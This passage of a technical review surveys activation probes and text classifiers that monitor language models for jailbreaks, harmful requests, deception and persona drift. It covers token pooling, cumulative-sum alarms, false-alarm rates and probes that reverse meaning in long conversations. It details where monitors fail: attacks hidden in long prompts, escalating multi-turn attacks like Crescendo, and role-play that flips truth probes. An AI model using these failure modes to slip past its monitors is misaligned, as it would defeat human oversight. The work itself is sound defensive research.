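Mean pooling therefore has the same weaknesses as the turn averages that Der and colleagues feed to their SAE. Scoring each token first still has an advantage, as *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) points out, because a heat map can then show which tokens led to an alarm. The equality does not hold for nonlinear probes.

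The best rule depends on where the evidence is. In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) compared six rules on Llama-3.3-70B, using probes for conversations in which the model's output could have serious real-world consequences. Attention, softmax and the mean did best, probably because the stakes usually depend on the whole conversation. The maximum and the rolling mean came close only on a set of medical dialogues, where particular words may reveal the stakes. The last token consistently did badly. In *Measuring Concept Content in Text from LLM Activations* (2026), however, the last token was best for detecting environmental content, and the maximum was best for social and governance content.

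Persona drift could take either form. An assistant might be slightly too intimate throughout its reply to the bereavement, which the mean is better suited to detect, or it might claim in one sentence to have lost a father too, which a window is better suited to detect. A monitor could calculate both scores with little computation, but each extra score adds another chance of a false alarm.

### Attacks hidden in long prompts

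In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) built probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks in prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash. They trained most of the probes only on short prompts, because including long ones made training 22 times as expensive. They then tested the probes on harmful requests placed before, after or between whole code repositories. The harmless long prompts in the test averaged more than 900,000 tokens.

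| Detector | Long attacks missed | Harmless long prompts flagged | Multi-turn attacks missed | Harmless security conversations flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 99.1% | 0.5% | 63.3% | 8.2% |
| Attention | 87.9% | 0.0% | 35.9% | 3.3% |
| EMA, α = 0.5 | 1.7% | 13.5% | 5.4% | 75.4% |
| Rolling attention | 3.0% | 1.2% | 26.3% | 11.5% |
| AlphaEvolve's design | 4.8% | 1.7% | 32.0% | 6.6% |
| Attention, trained on long prompts too | 1.3% | 1.2% | 29.3% | 4.9% |
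| Gemini 2.5 Flash reading the text | 6.1% | 0.7% | 13.5% | 19.7% |

Attention probes fail on long prompts because their weights have to add up to 1. In the earlier softmax example with φ = 1, the ten high-scoring tokens have over 99 per cent of the weight in a 400-token turn but only 8 per cent in a 900,000-token prompt, and the overall score falls from 7.96 to −0.26. In the results of Kramár and colleagues, the attention probe missed most of the attacks and flagged none of the harmless long prompts, which is the opposite of the "overtriggering" they describe.

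Their replacement takes an attention-weighted average within each window of ten tokens and returns the highest average. A token's weight depends only on the tokens in its window, so a long prompt cannot dilute the signal. The researchers also used AlphaEvolve, a system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites a program and builds on the best versions. After about 2,500 attempts, it found a design that also uses maxima. Overall, the two designs performed about equally well.

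The EMA probe missed few attacks but flagged three quarters of the harmless conversations about security. With α = 0.5 it behaves much like a maximum, which is more likely to be high in longer text. The percentages in that column are consistent with a test set of only 61 conversations, so small differences between the other probes mean little.

Rolling attention solved the problem of length but still missed about a quarter of multi-turn attacks, which begin harmlessly and become malicious over several turns. The training data contained only 41 such attacks. A ten-token window also cannot compare one turn with another, except through what the activations retain from earlier text.

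### Training a probe to ignore isolated spikes

The rule used to combine token scores during training affects what a probe learns. Training data usually has one label per exchange, but a live monitor has to score every token as it appears. If a harmful and a harmless reply start with the same words, training that gives every token its exchange's label pushes the score for those words towards 50 per cent harmful, although nothing harmful has happened yet.

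Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, made two changes to deal with this. During training, they average the scores over the last 16 tokens, so a single spike counts for little. They also weight the loss at each position by the exponential of this average. Low-scoring positions then have almost no influence on the loss, so the harmless opening of a harmful reply can keep its low score. A confident false alarm has a large influence, which suits their system because one flag blocks the rest of the reply. In a test on Claude Sonnet 4, each change reduced the share of jailbreaks that succeeded, and the two together reduced it most. For deployment, they replaced the window with an exponential moving average, which stores one number instead of the last 16 scores.

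This method still puts most weight on a reply's highest-scoring window. A biologist's harmless question can contain the same technical terms as a request for a weapon, and a few such terms may be enough to cause a false alarm. *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs* (He, Sel et al., April 2026) changes the training objective to require more evidence. During training, the probe's score for an exchange is the average of the exchange's eight highest 16-token means. A harmful exchange therefore needs several high-scoring windows to get a high score, while even the eight highest-scoring windows in a harmless exchange have to stay low.

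They also added a penalty on uneven scores:

penalty = Σ pₜ(z̄ₜ − μ)² / Σ pₜ

Here z̄ₜ is the mean score of the window ending at token t, pₜ is a weight between 0 and 1 that rises with z̄ₜ, and μ is the weighted average of all the z̄ₜ. The penalty applies only to harmless exchanges. A harmful exchange may contain evidence in several places, such as a request and a later follow-up, and evening out its scores would suppress real signals.

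At a false positive rate of 1 per cent, the method raised the detection rate by 35.55 per cent relative to strong streaming baselines, meaning probes that score text as it arrives. AUROC rose much less, from 97.4 to about 98.2 per cent, because it also counts performance at false-alarm rates that no deployed monitor could accept. He and colleagues therefore mostly report a version of AUROC with the false positive rate on a logarithmic scale, which gives more weight to low rates. These are the results on chemical weapons:

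| Training objective | Llama 3.1 | Qwen3 | Gemma 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cunningham and colleagues' | 78.9 | 73.5 | 76.4 |
| Top eight windows | 81.0 | 75.5 | 77.6 |
| Top eight windows, penalty on harmless exchanges | 81.7 | 76.2 | 78.1 |
| Top eight windows, penalty on all exchanges | 81.0 | 74.7 | 77.0 |

Most of the gain comes from using eight windows. The penalty adds 0.5 to 0.7 points, which is less than the typical variation between training runs. Even the gain from eight windows is within that variation on Llama.

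The eight windows also may not be independent evidence. Neighbouring windows share 15 of their 16 tokens, so the top eight can all come from one stretch of 23 tokens, and a single extreme token can raise all their scores. In the 400-token example, the top eight windows gave almost the same score as the best one. The objective requires evidence from a phrase rather than a single word, but that evidence can all come from the same part of the conversation.

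He and colleagues acknowledge that their probe still does worse on long professional conversations full of technical terms. A real discussion between chemists produces high scores in window after window, much as a plan for an attack would. The researchers suggest combining the windows with higher-level discourse structure.

Their results also suggest trying probes outside the residual stream. In both weapons domains, probes on the outputs of attention modules or MLPs did better than probes on the residual stream. For chemical weapons, probes on MLP outputs did better by 7 to 12 points on the logarithmic measure.

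### Adding up evidence over several turns

All the rules so far score one stretch of text. *Peak + Accumulation* (2026) points out that averaging turn scores would not show that a problem is persisting. Five turns that each score 0.6 have the same average as a single turn that scores 0.6.

The standard remedy is a cumulative sum, or CUSUM, which Page introduced in 1954:

Gₜ = max(0, Gₜ₋₁ + sₜ − k), with an alarm when Gₜ ≥ h

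Here sₜ is the score of turn t, k is a reference value that ordinary turns should stay below, and h is the threshold. Suppose five assistant turns score 0.1, 0.2, 0.5, 0.6 and 0.7, with k = 0.3 and h = 0.8. The sum stays at 0 for two turns, then rises to 0.2, 0.5 and 0.9, which triggers the alarm at turn five even though no single turn scores above 0.8. If one turn scored 0.9 and the following ones 0.1, the sum would rise to 0.6 and return to 0 three turns later.

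Gₜ is the largest total excess over k across all runs of turns ending at the current one, or 0 if no total is positive, so the starting point of the drift doesn't have to be known in advance. *Detecting Fluent Optimization-Based Adversarial Prompts via Sequential Entropy Changes* (2026) describes how to estimate that point from the last time the sum was 0. In the example, this puts the change at turn three.

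CUSUM gives the shortest worst-case delay for a given rate of false alarms if each step adds the log of how many times more likely the score is after the change than before it. In practice, nobody knows these probabilities exactly. *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* (2026) tested a version that assumed normal distributions for 33 features of the generated text. That version took 41 tokens to detect that a model had started making things up, and a recurrent network trained on the same task was much faster.

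#### A cumulative sum over activations

*SafeDream* (Yan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) applies CUSUM to risk scores read from the activations of Qwen2.5-7B. Before each reply, it projects an activation from layer 19 onto five safety-related directions and adds 64 learned values, and a small network turns the result into a risk score. The log-odds of this score go into the sum. When the sum is fairly high but below the alarm threshold, another network predicts how the sum would change over three more turns, once with harmful user messages and once with harmless ones. A large gap between the two predictions also raises the alarm.

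On jailbreak conversations of about five turns, the full system caught 88.7 per cent of attacks, on average 1.11 turns before the model complied, and flagged 7.9 per cent of harmless conversations. Without CUSUM, it caught 93.8 per cent of attacks, on average 1.49 turns ahead, but flagged 13.8 per cent of harmless conversations. With CUSUM, the system therefore raised fewer false alarms but warned later and missed more attacks. The absolute figures may be too favourable, because GPT-4o wrote all the harmless conversations and a different system produced the attacks, so a detector trained on this data could partly be recognising writing style.

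The sum could also rise over a long harmless conversation, which these tests would not show. Yan and colleagues set k to the average log-odds in harmless conversations, so random variation pushes the sum up as often as down. Because the sum cannot go below 0, it tends to grow with the square root of the number of turns. After 100 harmless turns, it would typically be four to five times as high as after five. Setting k somewhat above the harmless average prevents this steady growth but makes slow drift harder to detect.

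*The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning* (2026) had less encouraging results when it tested change detection on longer dialogues with scheduled drift. It took rules that had worked on GPT-4o-mini and applied them unchanged to Llama 3 70B and Gemma 3 12B. CUSUM caught 6 of 18 drifting dialogues in one model and 1 of 18 in the other. A threshold rule on a different measure caught 11 and 16, but also raised alarms in 6 and 3 of the 12 dialogues without drift. Part of the problem was that the CUSUM monitor could not raise an alarm before turn 40, although the first change came at turn 34. Even so, the results suggest that thresholds that work on one model may not work on another.

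### False alarms in long conversations

False alarms accumulate over turns just as they do over tokens. For n independent checks, each with a false-alarm probability of p, the chance of at least one is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each turn has a 1 per cent chance of a false alarm, independent of the other turns, a 50-turn conversation has a 39 per cent chance of at least one. Keeping that chance to 5 per cent would require a false-alarm rate of about 0.1 per cent per turn. A detection rate measured at 1 per cent false alarms per exchange is therefore a poor guide to how the same probe would perform over a long conversation.

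Since the scores in a real conversation are not independent, a better method is to run the whole monitor on many harmless conversations, record the monitor's highest score in each, and choose a threshold that only 5 per cent of these maxima exceed. This works for CUSUM too, but only for conversations of similar length, because CUSUM will cross any fixed threshold by chance if the conversation is long enough.

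Thresholds strict enough to make false alarms rare over a whole sequence can miss most real changes. In one experiment, *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning* used 2,000 shuffled sequences to set thresholds that limited the chance of any false alarm in a sequence to 5 per cent. The best configuration then detected 6.7 per cent of the real changes.

Length can also mislead researchers who evaluate a monitor. If the harmful conversations in a test set are longer than the harmless ones, a score that grows with every turn will look effective. *Stateful Guardrails for Multi-Turn LLM Systems* (2026) checked for this in a small sample of real conversations, 59 harmful and 59 harmless. Length alone had an AUROC of 0.68, while one of the paper's risk scores had 0.59.

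A monitor can tolerate more false alarms if an alarm leads to a closer look rather than a refusal. In Cunningham and colleagues' final system, a probe sends about 5.5 per cent of traffic to a text classifier, and the combined score leads to a refusal in 0.05 per cent of cases.

### Detectors that read the whole conversation

The main alternative to a probe is a second model that reads the text. Reading a whole conversation at once takes a lot of computation, because attention compares every token with every other. For 24 turns of 256 tokens, that is about 38 million pairs per layer. *Scalable Hierarchical Attention Transformers for Multi-Turn Jailbreak Detection in Long Conversations* (Hu, Salih and colleagues, 2026) avoids most of this computation by encoding each turn separately. A smaller network then compares the turn summaries and can look up individual words when needed. On 14,038 conversations,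 the detector caught 92.1 per cent of jailbreaks, and 95.9 per cent of its alarms were correct. Its F1 score of 0.94 was 0.07 higher than that of Claude Opus 4.7, with half the false-alarm rate. The detector reads only the most recent 24 turns, so in a longer conversation it would no longer have access to a task assigned at the start.

Neither probes nor text classifiers are consistently better. At a 1 per cent false-alarm rate, McKenzie and colleagues' best probe caught 43 per cent of high-stakes cases and the best text-reading model caught 55 per cent. In tests by He and colleagues on Llama 3.1, again using the logarithmic measure, their probe and a fine-tuned classifier were level on biological weapons, the probe was 10 points ahead on chemical weapons, and the classifier was 7.5 points ahead on general high-stakes conversations. In Kramár and colleagues' multi-turn tests, Gemini 2.5 Flash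 missed half as many attacks as the rolling attention probe but flagged more of the harmless conversations.

Probes and text classifiers work well together because they tend to make different mistakes. Cunningham and colleagues found that averaging the scores of a probe and a small text classifier stopped more jailbreaks than using either alone. Kramár and colleagues used a probe first and sent only the uncertain cases to Gemini 2.5 Flash. This combination had a lower error than Flash alone at roughly a fiftieth of the cost, although the error bars were wide.

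#### What earlier turns add

Some requests make sense only across several turns. *The Prompt Is Not the Query* (2026) analysed ordinary conversations from two collections and found that no single user turn contained every part of the request in 25 per cent of conversations in one collection and 32 per cent in the other. Attackers can also split a request deliberately. In *Jailbreak Detection on Large Language Models via Contrastive Prototype Structures*, Qiu and Li (2026) tested their text detector on attacks that spread instructions over several user turns. The detector was more accurate when it read all the user's messages so far than when it read only the latest.

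A reply can also look harmless when read without the message it answers. Some attackers got a model to call dangerous chemicals "food flavorings", and a classifier that saw only the reply could not tell what the term meant. When Cunningham and colleagues gave their classifier the whole exchange, the rate at which human testers found serious weaknesses fell by about half, from 13 in 695,000 queries to 2 in 226,000. The second count is too small for a precise comparison.

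Attention already gives a probe on the current turn some information about earlier turns, so including those turns should help a probe less than it helps a text detector that sees only the latest message. But *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) points out that each activation holds this context only in compressed form, and that pooling can recover information no single token keeps. *NeuroFilter* (2026) uses this context more directly by subtracting the activation after the previous turn from the one after the current turn. This measures how much the activations changed between turns, though slow drift would produce only small differences at each step.

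More history can also make detection worse. *Does the Unsafe Gradient Survive a Conversation?* (2026) tested a detector based on a model's gradients, and its AUROC fell from 0.81 with one turn to 0.76 with three because harmless earlier turns diluted the signal. Hu and colleagues' detector became much worse when a plain average of the turn summaries replaced the network that compares turns. Dilution therefore happens across turns as well as within them, so a monitor that uses history needs some way to give the relevant turns more weight.

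## Whether a measured direction keeps its meaning during a conversation

Pooling rules and thresholds are of little use if a probe's score no longer measures what it measured in training. Researchers usually fit directions on short prompts, which are easy to write and label. If they then use such a direction to monitor turn thirty of a conversation, they are assuming that the direction still measures the same property.

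Suppose the score on an "in character" direction falls over thirty turns of conversation. The assistant may have left its persona, or the long conversation may have changed how the model represents the persona. Lu and colleagues, who extracted a direction for the default Assistant persona, think a single linear direction is probably the wrong description of it even before any such change.

A conversation can raise or lower all of a probe's scores together, which a new threshold can correct. It can also change which cases score higher than others, a problem that changing the threshold does not fix.

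### Measuring a reversal

Lampinen, Li and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested whether a measured direction keeps its meaning during a conversation, mainly on Gemma 3 27B (*Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, 2026). They used yes/no questions with a balance of factual "yes" and "no" answers, so a probe could not succeed by detecting the word "yes". Generic questions, such as "Can sound travel through the vacuum of space?", should have the same answer in any context. Conversation-relevant questions concern the conversation's topic, such as "Do you experience qualia?" (qualia are subjective conscious experiences).

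The researchers added each question to the end of a conversation twice, once with the answer "Yes" and once with "No", and recorded the activation at the answer token. They trained a linear probe on 90 per cent of the generic questions to distinguish factual answers from non-factual ones. The margin score shows how well the probe separates the two:

margin = Σᵢ [φ(qᵢ, aᵢ⁺) − φ(qᵢ, aᵢ⁻)]

Here φ is the probe's output before conversion to a probability, aᵢ⁺ is the factual answer to question qᵢ, and aᵢ⁻ is the non-factual one. If the factual answer scores 2 and the non-factual answer scores −1, the question adds 3 to the margin. If a conversation swaps the two scores, the question adds −3.

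If the conversation instead lowers both scores by 4, to −2 and −5, the question still adds 3, although a monitor with a threshold of 0 would classify both answers as non-factual. The margin therefore detects reversals but misses shifts that affect both answers equally. In one of the conversations below, the scores of all answers moved somewhat towards "non-factual", so designers of a monitor also need to check the separate scores.

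### Opposite day

The first test was a short prompt in which the user says it is opposite day and asks for the opposite of every real answer. The assistant agrees and then answers two questions wrongly. Before this exchange, the probe cleanly separated factual from non-factual answers to generic questions that were not in its training data. The separation became much weaker after the instruction and reversed after the two examples. A direction for ethical answers also reversed.

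Gemma's own answers also changed, from 99.0 per cent correct on the general factual questions with no preceding conversation to 11.8 per cent on opposite day. The probe may therefore have been detecting the answer expected of the assistant, which is normally the factual one.

To separate factual correctness from the expected answer, Lampinen and colleagues added opposite-day versions of the generic questions to the training set, still labelled by factual correctness, and refitted the probe. A probe that tracked only the expected answer would get most of these examples wrong. They used the refitted probe for the remaining factuality tests.

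### Two long conversations

One of the two longer conversations was a published exchange about whether a model is conscious. In the other, the assistant explains the spiritual power of chakras and ends up describing itself as a god. Gemma wrote neither conversation, but the researchers placed both in its context as though the assistant's messages were its own.

The margin for generic questions stayed roughly the same in both conversations. The margin for conversation-relevant questions started out positive and became negative, so the probe now rated the false answers as more factual than the true ones. Gemma's own accuracy followed a similar pattern:

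| Questions | No conversation | Opposite day | Consciousness conversation | Chakras conversation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General facts | 99.0% | 11.8% | 95.0% | 95.0% |
| Model identity | 90.0% | 26.7% | 86.7% | 63.3% |
| Consciousness | 86.4% | 45.5% | 36.4% | Not reported |
| Chakras | 77.8% | Not reported | Not reported | 0% |

The consciousness labels are disputable because they class denials of experience as factual. The chakras conversation has clearer right answers, and it affected Gemma's accuracy more. Accuracy on identity questions, such as "Are you a large language model?", fell by more than a quarter in that conversation, even though these questions belong to the generic set. Accuracy is evidently less stable on questions about the model itself than on questions about sound in a vacuum, which matters for monitoring a persona.

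The choice of layer made little difference. The reversal appeared about a third of the way up the model, where factuality first became reliably decodable, and continued through the later layers. The original probe, trained without opposite-day examples, gave similar results, so refitting it with them did little to prevent the reversal.

### What makes the reversal stronger or weaker

The researchers saw a similar reversal when they repeated the user's side of the consciousness conversation with Gemma itself, changing the user's messages only where Gemma's replies required it. The assistant's messages can therefore affect the probe whether or not Gemma wrote them. This fits the evidence that some models mark assistant messages as their own even when someone else wrote them.

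The reversal can also be undone quickly. In a scripted argument between two copies of a model, one insisting that they are conscious and the other denying it, the margin swung back and forth depending on whose turn it was. In the chakras conversation, the margin for questions about chakras recovered substantially but not fully after one added exchange, in which the user says the model is being evaluated and the assistant criticises its earlier replies. Unexpectedly, the margin for generic questions fell, although Gemma still answered 94.8 per cent of them correctly.

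Stories changed the margin much less than the conversations did. It hardly changed after the assistant wrote a story about a civilisation inside the sun, and changed somewhat more after a story about a language model named Gemma becoming conscious. The subject alone is therefore not enough to cause a full reversal.

The 12-billion-parameter Gemma 3 showed a weaker reversal, and the 4-billion-parameter version changed little, perhaps because the smaller model makes less use of context. Qwen3 14B reversed on opposite day, but it could not be used to test the consciousness conversation because it answered only 52.2 per cent of those questions correctly to begin with, which left little separation to lose.

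Directions found without labels did not reliably keep their meaning either. Contrast-consistent search looks for a direction that gives consistent readings on the "yes" and "no" versions of a question. Lampinen and colleagues ran it 100 times and kept the 70 directions that classified at least 90 per cent of generic questions correctly with no preceding conversation. After a long conversation, even these directions often did worse than chance on generic questions.

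Steering was unreliable too. The researchers found a direction at the token before the answer that made Gemma more likely to say "yes" in an empty context. After the chakras conversation, adding the same direction made "no" more likely. After the consciousness conversation, it had roughly the same effect as in the empty context. An intervention that works in one long conversation may therefore fail in another.

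### Belief, role or the wrong measurement

The reversal might mean that Gemma's beliefs had changed, that Gemma was playing a character with different beliefs, or that the probe had never measured factuality. In the scripted argument, Gemma's beliefs would have to change with every message, which counts against the first explanation. The partial recovery after one critical exchange also suggests that what changed was less settled than a belief.

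Lampinen and colleagues favour role-play as the explanation. It explains both the swings in the argument and why a story has less effect than a conversation in which the assistant itself makes the strange claims. But a probe that detects the answer expected of the assistant at that moment would give the same results. In both long conversations, the margin was positive for questions about general facts, which Gemma mostly answered correctly, and negative for the relevant questions, which it mostly answered wrongly. Apart from opposite day, which was in the training set, nothing in these two tests shows the probe matching the facts when Gemma's answers contradict them.

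von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, give good reason to suspect the probes. They tested earlier truth and deception probes on models playing characters such as a flat-earther or a medieval physician. When the true answers came from the default assistant and the false ones from the character, most probes did well, but they could do so by detecting the system prompt. The researchers then placed both answers under the character's prompt. On Gemma 3 27B, one probe's AUROC fell from 0.98 to 0.20.

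Another test paired correct answers that broke a formatting instruction with wrong answers that followed it. For example, the system prompt might require square brackets, and the possible answers to 7 + 6 would be "(13)" and "[11]". On Llama 3.3 70B, all but one of the earlier probes rated the wrong answer in the required format as more truthful, and the remaining probe's scores were reversed on other tests. These probes had apparently learned to detect compliance as well as truth.

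Von Klinski and colleagues used a remedy similar to the opposite-day refit. They added training questions with a system prompt that called for the wrong answer, and labelled the answers by whether they were factually correct. When both answers appeared under the character's prompt, the resulting probe scored 0.98 on Llama 3.3 70B and 0.90 on Gemma 3 27B.

It is unclear why this worked when the opposite-day refit did not. Von Klinski and colleagues used a one-line character description and a single question, and read the token that ends the assistant's message rather than the answer itself. A long conversation may change a model's representations in ways that a one-line description does not, or their probe may have had better training data. Running their probe on the chakras conversation would help settle this, since both studies used Gemma 3 27B.

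Role-play does not always move a truth probe much. Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026), in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, had Llama 3.3 70B play historical figures such as Darwin, and used a probe to score false claims that the figure would have believed. Fine-tuning the model on answers in character raised the scores of these claims by only 0.05, on a scale where false statements average 0 and true ones average 1. They also tested emergent misalignment, where training on narrow harmful data, such as bad medical advice, makes a model misaligned much more broadly. This raised the scores of false claims about historical evils by 0.28.

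The models' behaviour differed in the same way. When asked "Are you sure? Many experts disagree", the fine-tuned characters stood by 14 per cent of their false claims and the misaligned model stood by 56 per cent. This suggests a model can play a character convincingly while still representing the facts correctly. Sturgeon and colleagues took their measurements with the statements in the user's message, but moving them to the assistant's turn did not significantly change the results.

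It is not yet clear from the evidence whether role-play or a faulty probe is the cause, and the two need different fixes. Better training data could fix a probe that had learned the wrong property. If the role itself changes the representation, a monitor may need a different direction for each role. *Personas Seem to Shape How Models Represent Behaviours* supports the role-play explanation for traits such as assertiveness. Directions extracted under different personas differed, and probe effectiveness varied accordingly. A persona monitor could therefore become less accurate just as the model leaves its usual persona.

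### Other signals in later turns

Probes for answerability, like probes for factuality, can fail in dialogue. In *Knowing When Not to Answer*, Kamiński, Galyukshev and colleagues (2026) trained probes on single prompts to detect questions that cannot be answered from the information given, then applied them to 423 conversations in which the user reveals a task one detail at a time. On these conversations, AUROC was between 0.20 and 0.55 for three of the four models in the middle and late layers, where the probes had worked best on single prompts. An AUROC of 0.20 means the probe usually ranked the cases in the wrong order.

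Probes trained on the conversations themselves scored about 0.93. Their directions were 57 to 81 degrees away from the single-prompt directions, where 90 degrees would mean no overlap. But a turn's relative position in the conversation predicted the label just as well, since early turns nearly always lack information and late ones usually don't. Among turns with the same number, the new probes averaged about 0.8, no better than a classifier that counted the user's words. Retraining therefore restored the score, but these results don't show that the probes measured anything beyond the text.

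In *Seeing the Forest for the Trees*, Simhi, Nikankin and colleagues (2026) followed a direction for agreement through ten-round debates between two copies of a model. They fitted a separate direction at each turn. Each was most similar to those of the neighbouring turns, and the direction changed less after the first few turns, which looks like gradual rotation rather than random variation. A single direction fitted across turns gave noisy readings within each debate, and after a change of opinion the models stated the new view before the readings fully reflected it. Part of this delay may arise because they fitted that direction only on turns before the first change of opinion, then used it on later ones.

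*Does the Unsafe Gradient Survive a Conversation?* examines whether a signal for detecting single-prompt jailbreaks still works in dialogue. The detector pairs a user's message with a compliant reply such as "Sure" and calculates the gradient, which describes how the model's parameters would have to change to make that reply more likely. The score is the cosine between this gradient and the average gradient for known unsafe prompts, so the detector compares directions in parameter space rather than activation space.

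The signal partly survived on Llama 3.1 8B. *Does the Unsafe Gradient Survive a Conversation?* reports that, with windows of three user turns, the signal distinguished human-written jailbreaks from polished synthetic conversations with an AUROC of 0.98, but from real conversations with an AUROC of 0.76. The threshold that flagged 8.7 per cent of the synthetic conversations flagged 90.9 per cent of the real ones. The synthetic conversations were shorter, so length probably accounts for some of the difference.

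The signal did not detect Crescendo, an automated attack that starts with harmless questions and escalates. AUROC was 0.50 with single turns and 0.31 with three-turn windows, where successful attacks tended to score below ordinary conversations. On Qwen2.5-7B, AUROC was only 0.55 to 0.59 even for the human-written attacks. Scoring the whole history worked best on Qwen, whereas scoring single turns had worked best on Llama, so dilution by earlier turns cannot fully explain the weak results. Building the reference gradient from multi-turn attacks did not help in a pilot with 20 attacks.

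### Checks before trusting a late reading

#### Calibration on late segments

A monitor's designers should test it on labelled segments from the turns where it will run, such as turns 5, 15 and 30. If AUROC stays steady but the scores shift, each range of turns needs its own threshold. If AUROC falls towards 0.5 or below, the direction needs refitting. The designers can then compare drifted and sound segments at the same turn number to check that the new probe is not just detecting how late it is in the conversation.

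A probe can sometimes be refitted without long training examples. Kramár and colleagues reported a test error of 2.53 per cent for the AlphaEvolve probe, which was trained only on short prompts, and 2.38 per cent for an attention probe trained on both short and long prompts. However, their result concerns attacks hidden in long prompts, and a better pooling rule cannot correct a direction that has reversed. A probe trained only on short prompts still has to be tested on long ones.

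*Telling FIBS* (2026) shows how to build such cases for lie detection, with texts of about 5,500 to 190,000 tokens. In one type, a model answers a factual question under a system prompt that tells it either to be honest or to maintain a lie. The user expresses doubt, asks for an analysis of a long passage, and then asks whether the first answer was a lie. In another type, several unrelated conversations are added before an exchange, and the exchange's final reply stays the same. Comparing that reply's score with and without the added conversations would show how much they change the score.

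#### Control questions

The margin score can also serve as a check while the monitor is in use. At intervals, the system copies the conversation, adds generic questions with both possible answers to the copy, and calculates the margin. It should use a copy because the questions might change the role the model is playing, as Lampinen and colleagues acknowledge.

A negative margin is a strong reason to distrust the probe, but a positive margin is only weak evidence that the probe is reliable. In the chakras conversation, the margin stayed positive on generic questions while it reversed on the relevant ones. The question set should therefore include questions close to the current topic whose answers are not in dispute.

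For a persona probe, the control items can be pairs of replies to the same message. In the running conversation, the user might ask how long the fix will take. One prepared reply answers normally, and the other claims that the assistant is grieving too. If the probe no longer scores the normal reply as more in character at turn thirty, a low score on the assistant's real reply is weak evidence of drift.

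#### Matched conversations without drift

The comparison conversations should match the drifting ones in length, topics and pattern of turns, but the assistant should stay in character throughout. For the running example, a good match would be a conversation with another bereaved user who has a broken script, in which the assistant comforts the user without claiming any grief of its own. If the score falls as far in that conversation, the probe is responding to the bereavement rather than to a change of persona.

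Researchers can easily produce such pairs by replaying one transcript and rewriting only the replies that drift. They should still check some pairs in live conversation, since Lampinen and colleagues compared the two methods on only one conversation. The sound conversations should also include real ones, because the jailbreak threshold set on synthetic text performed badly on ordinary users.

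## Detecting persona drift

Persona drift is a model's gradual move away from the character it was trained or told to keep. To test a monitor that reads activations, whether on late turns or matched conversations, researchers need to know which replies drifted, and they have to judge that from the text the model wrote. They measure drift in several ways that do not always agree, which limits how well they can test the monitor.

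### Drift in what a model writes

Early work gave a model a character in its system prompt and checked how long the character lasted. Li and colleagues reported in 2024 that LLaMA-2-70B drifted significantly within eight rounds of conversation with itself. *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026) recounts their suggested explanation, attention decay. As the conversation grows, the system prompt competes with more text and has less influence on each reply. LLaMA-2-70B is now several generations old. Attention decay also cannot fully explain drift from a default persona, because that persona comes from training rather than from a prompt.

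A simple way to measure drift is to ask the model about its character before the conversation and again later. Luo and Laban (2026), in *SPASM*, did this with simulated clients who sought advice from a second model. They turned each answer into a text embedding E and calculated

drift at turn t = 1 − cos(E(answer before the conversation), E(answer at turn t))

The questions covered the client's concerns, emotions and motivations, and an unchanged answer scores 0. In all three models tested, drift was lower when the client received the history labelled from its own point of view, as "self" and "partner", than when it received a standard transcript. Some drift may therefore come from confusion about who said what. However, the measure would also count appropriate changes as drift, such as a client becoming less anxious after good advice.

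Labelling each turn avoids this dependence on a first answer. *Voice-Based Conversational Agents as AI Care Assistants* (2026) labelled every turn in 449 sessions from the care of older adults, including wellness and memory check-ins. The assistant drifted from its role in 455 of 4,338 turns, across 160 sessions. Those turns formed 214 unbroken runs, so the average lapse lasted about two turns. A cumulative detector tuned to slow drift would miss many of these lapses. In five of the six session types, drift was rare at the start and most common in the late middle. In one type of memory check-in, it peaked at 30 per cent of turns, about three quarters of the way through.

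Other behaviour also appears late in conversations. *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), a benchmark of undesirable chatbot behaviour, cites evidence that most human-like behaviours first appear after several turns. It also cites a study of users who reported psychological harm, in which chatbots claimed sentience far more often in long conversations.

### Long coding sessions

The largest behavioural test found a different pattern. Ding, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *CONTEXTECHO*, collected 57 real working sessions with the coding agents Claude Code and Codex CLI, and used one of them to compare 23 models. At chosen points, they copied the session, told the model to set the coding task aside, and asked a question such as "What's your favorite programming language?" They then discarded the copy, so the question could not affect the session. A judge model scored each answer from 0 (drifted) to 3 (fully assistant-like).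 The researchers asked the same questions after an equally long stretch of meaningless filler text and calculated

drift gap = mean score after filler − mean score after the real session

A question contributes a gap of 3 if a model says it has no preferences after the filler (a score of 3) but answers "Python" after the session (a score of 0). In the comparison session, which had 1,242 user turns, 17 of the 23 models had a gap of at least 0.30. Factual questions, such as what the capital of France is, showed no comparable gap.

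The researchers then measured four Claude models early in the session, where one step is a single action or message by the agent:

| Model | Step 1 | Step 5 | Step 25 | Step 250 | Step 1,500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.5 | 0.68 | 0.44 | 0.64 | 0.72 | 0.84 |
| Haiku 4.5 | 0.24 | 0.64 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.80 |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.68 | 0.92 | 0.60 |
| Opus 4.1 | 0.08 | −0.08 | −0.08 | −0.12 | −0.12 |

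Sonnet 4.5 had most of its gap after a single step, too soon for a gradual change. Across all 57 sessions, the gap was present at the first measurement and declined slightly afterwards. It changed little when the software condensed the session's earlier content. An unrelated coding session produced almost the same gap as the real one. These results look more like a quick switch to a different way of talking than gradual drift.

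The gap also depends on the comparison. It was 0.20 against filler text and 0.68 against an empty context, which suggests that much of the difference from a fresh chat comes with any long context.

The size of the effect also depends on the judge. The average gap over the 57 sessions was 0.17 with the main judge, but averages from five judge models ranged from −0.12 to 0.17, so even the direction of the gap varied. Their rankings of which models drift most were more consistent. Tests added in September 2026 gave gaps of 1.20 for Claude Opus 5, 0.16 for Claude Fable 5.1 and 0.01 for GPT-6. Naming a favourite language is a mild departure, and a monitor for harmful drift could reasonably ignore it.

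Ding and colleagues largely reversed the change by inserting a reminder of about 78 tokens once before the question. With the reminder, nearly all the models scored close to the maximum. But the reminder explicitly states that the model has no aesthetic preferences, which nearly supplies the expected answer.

### Models in conversation with each other

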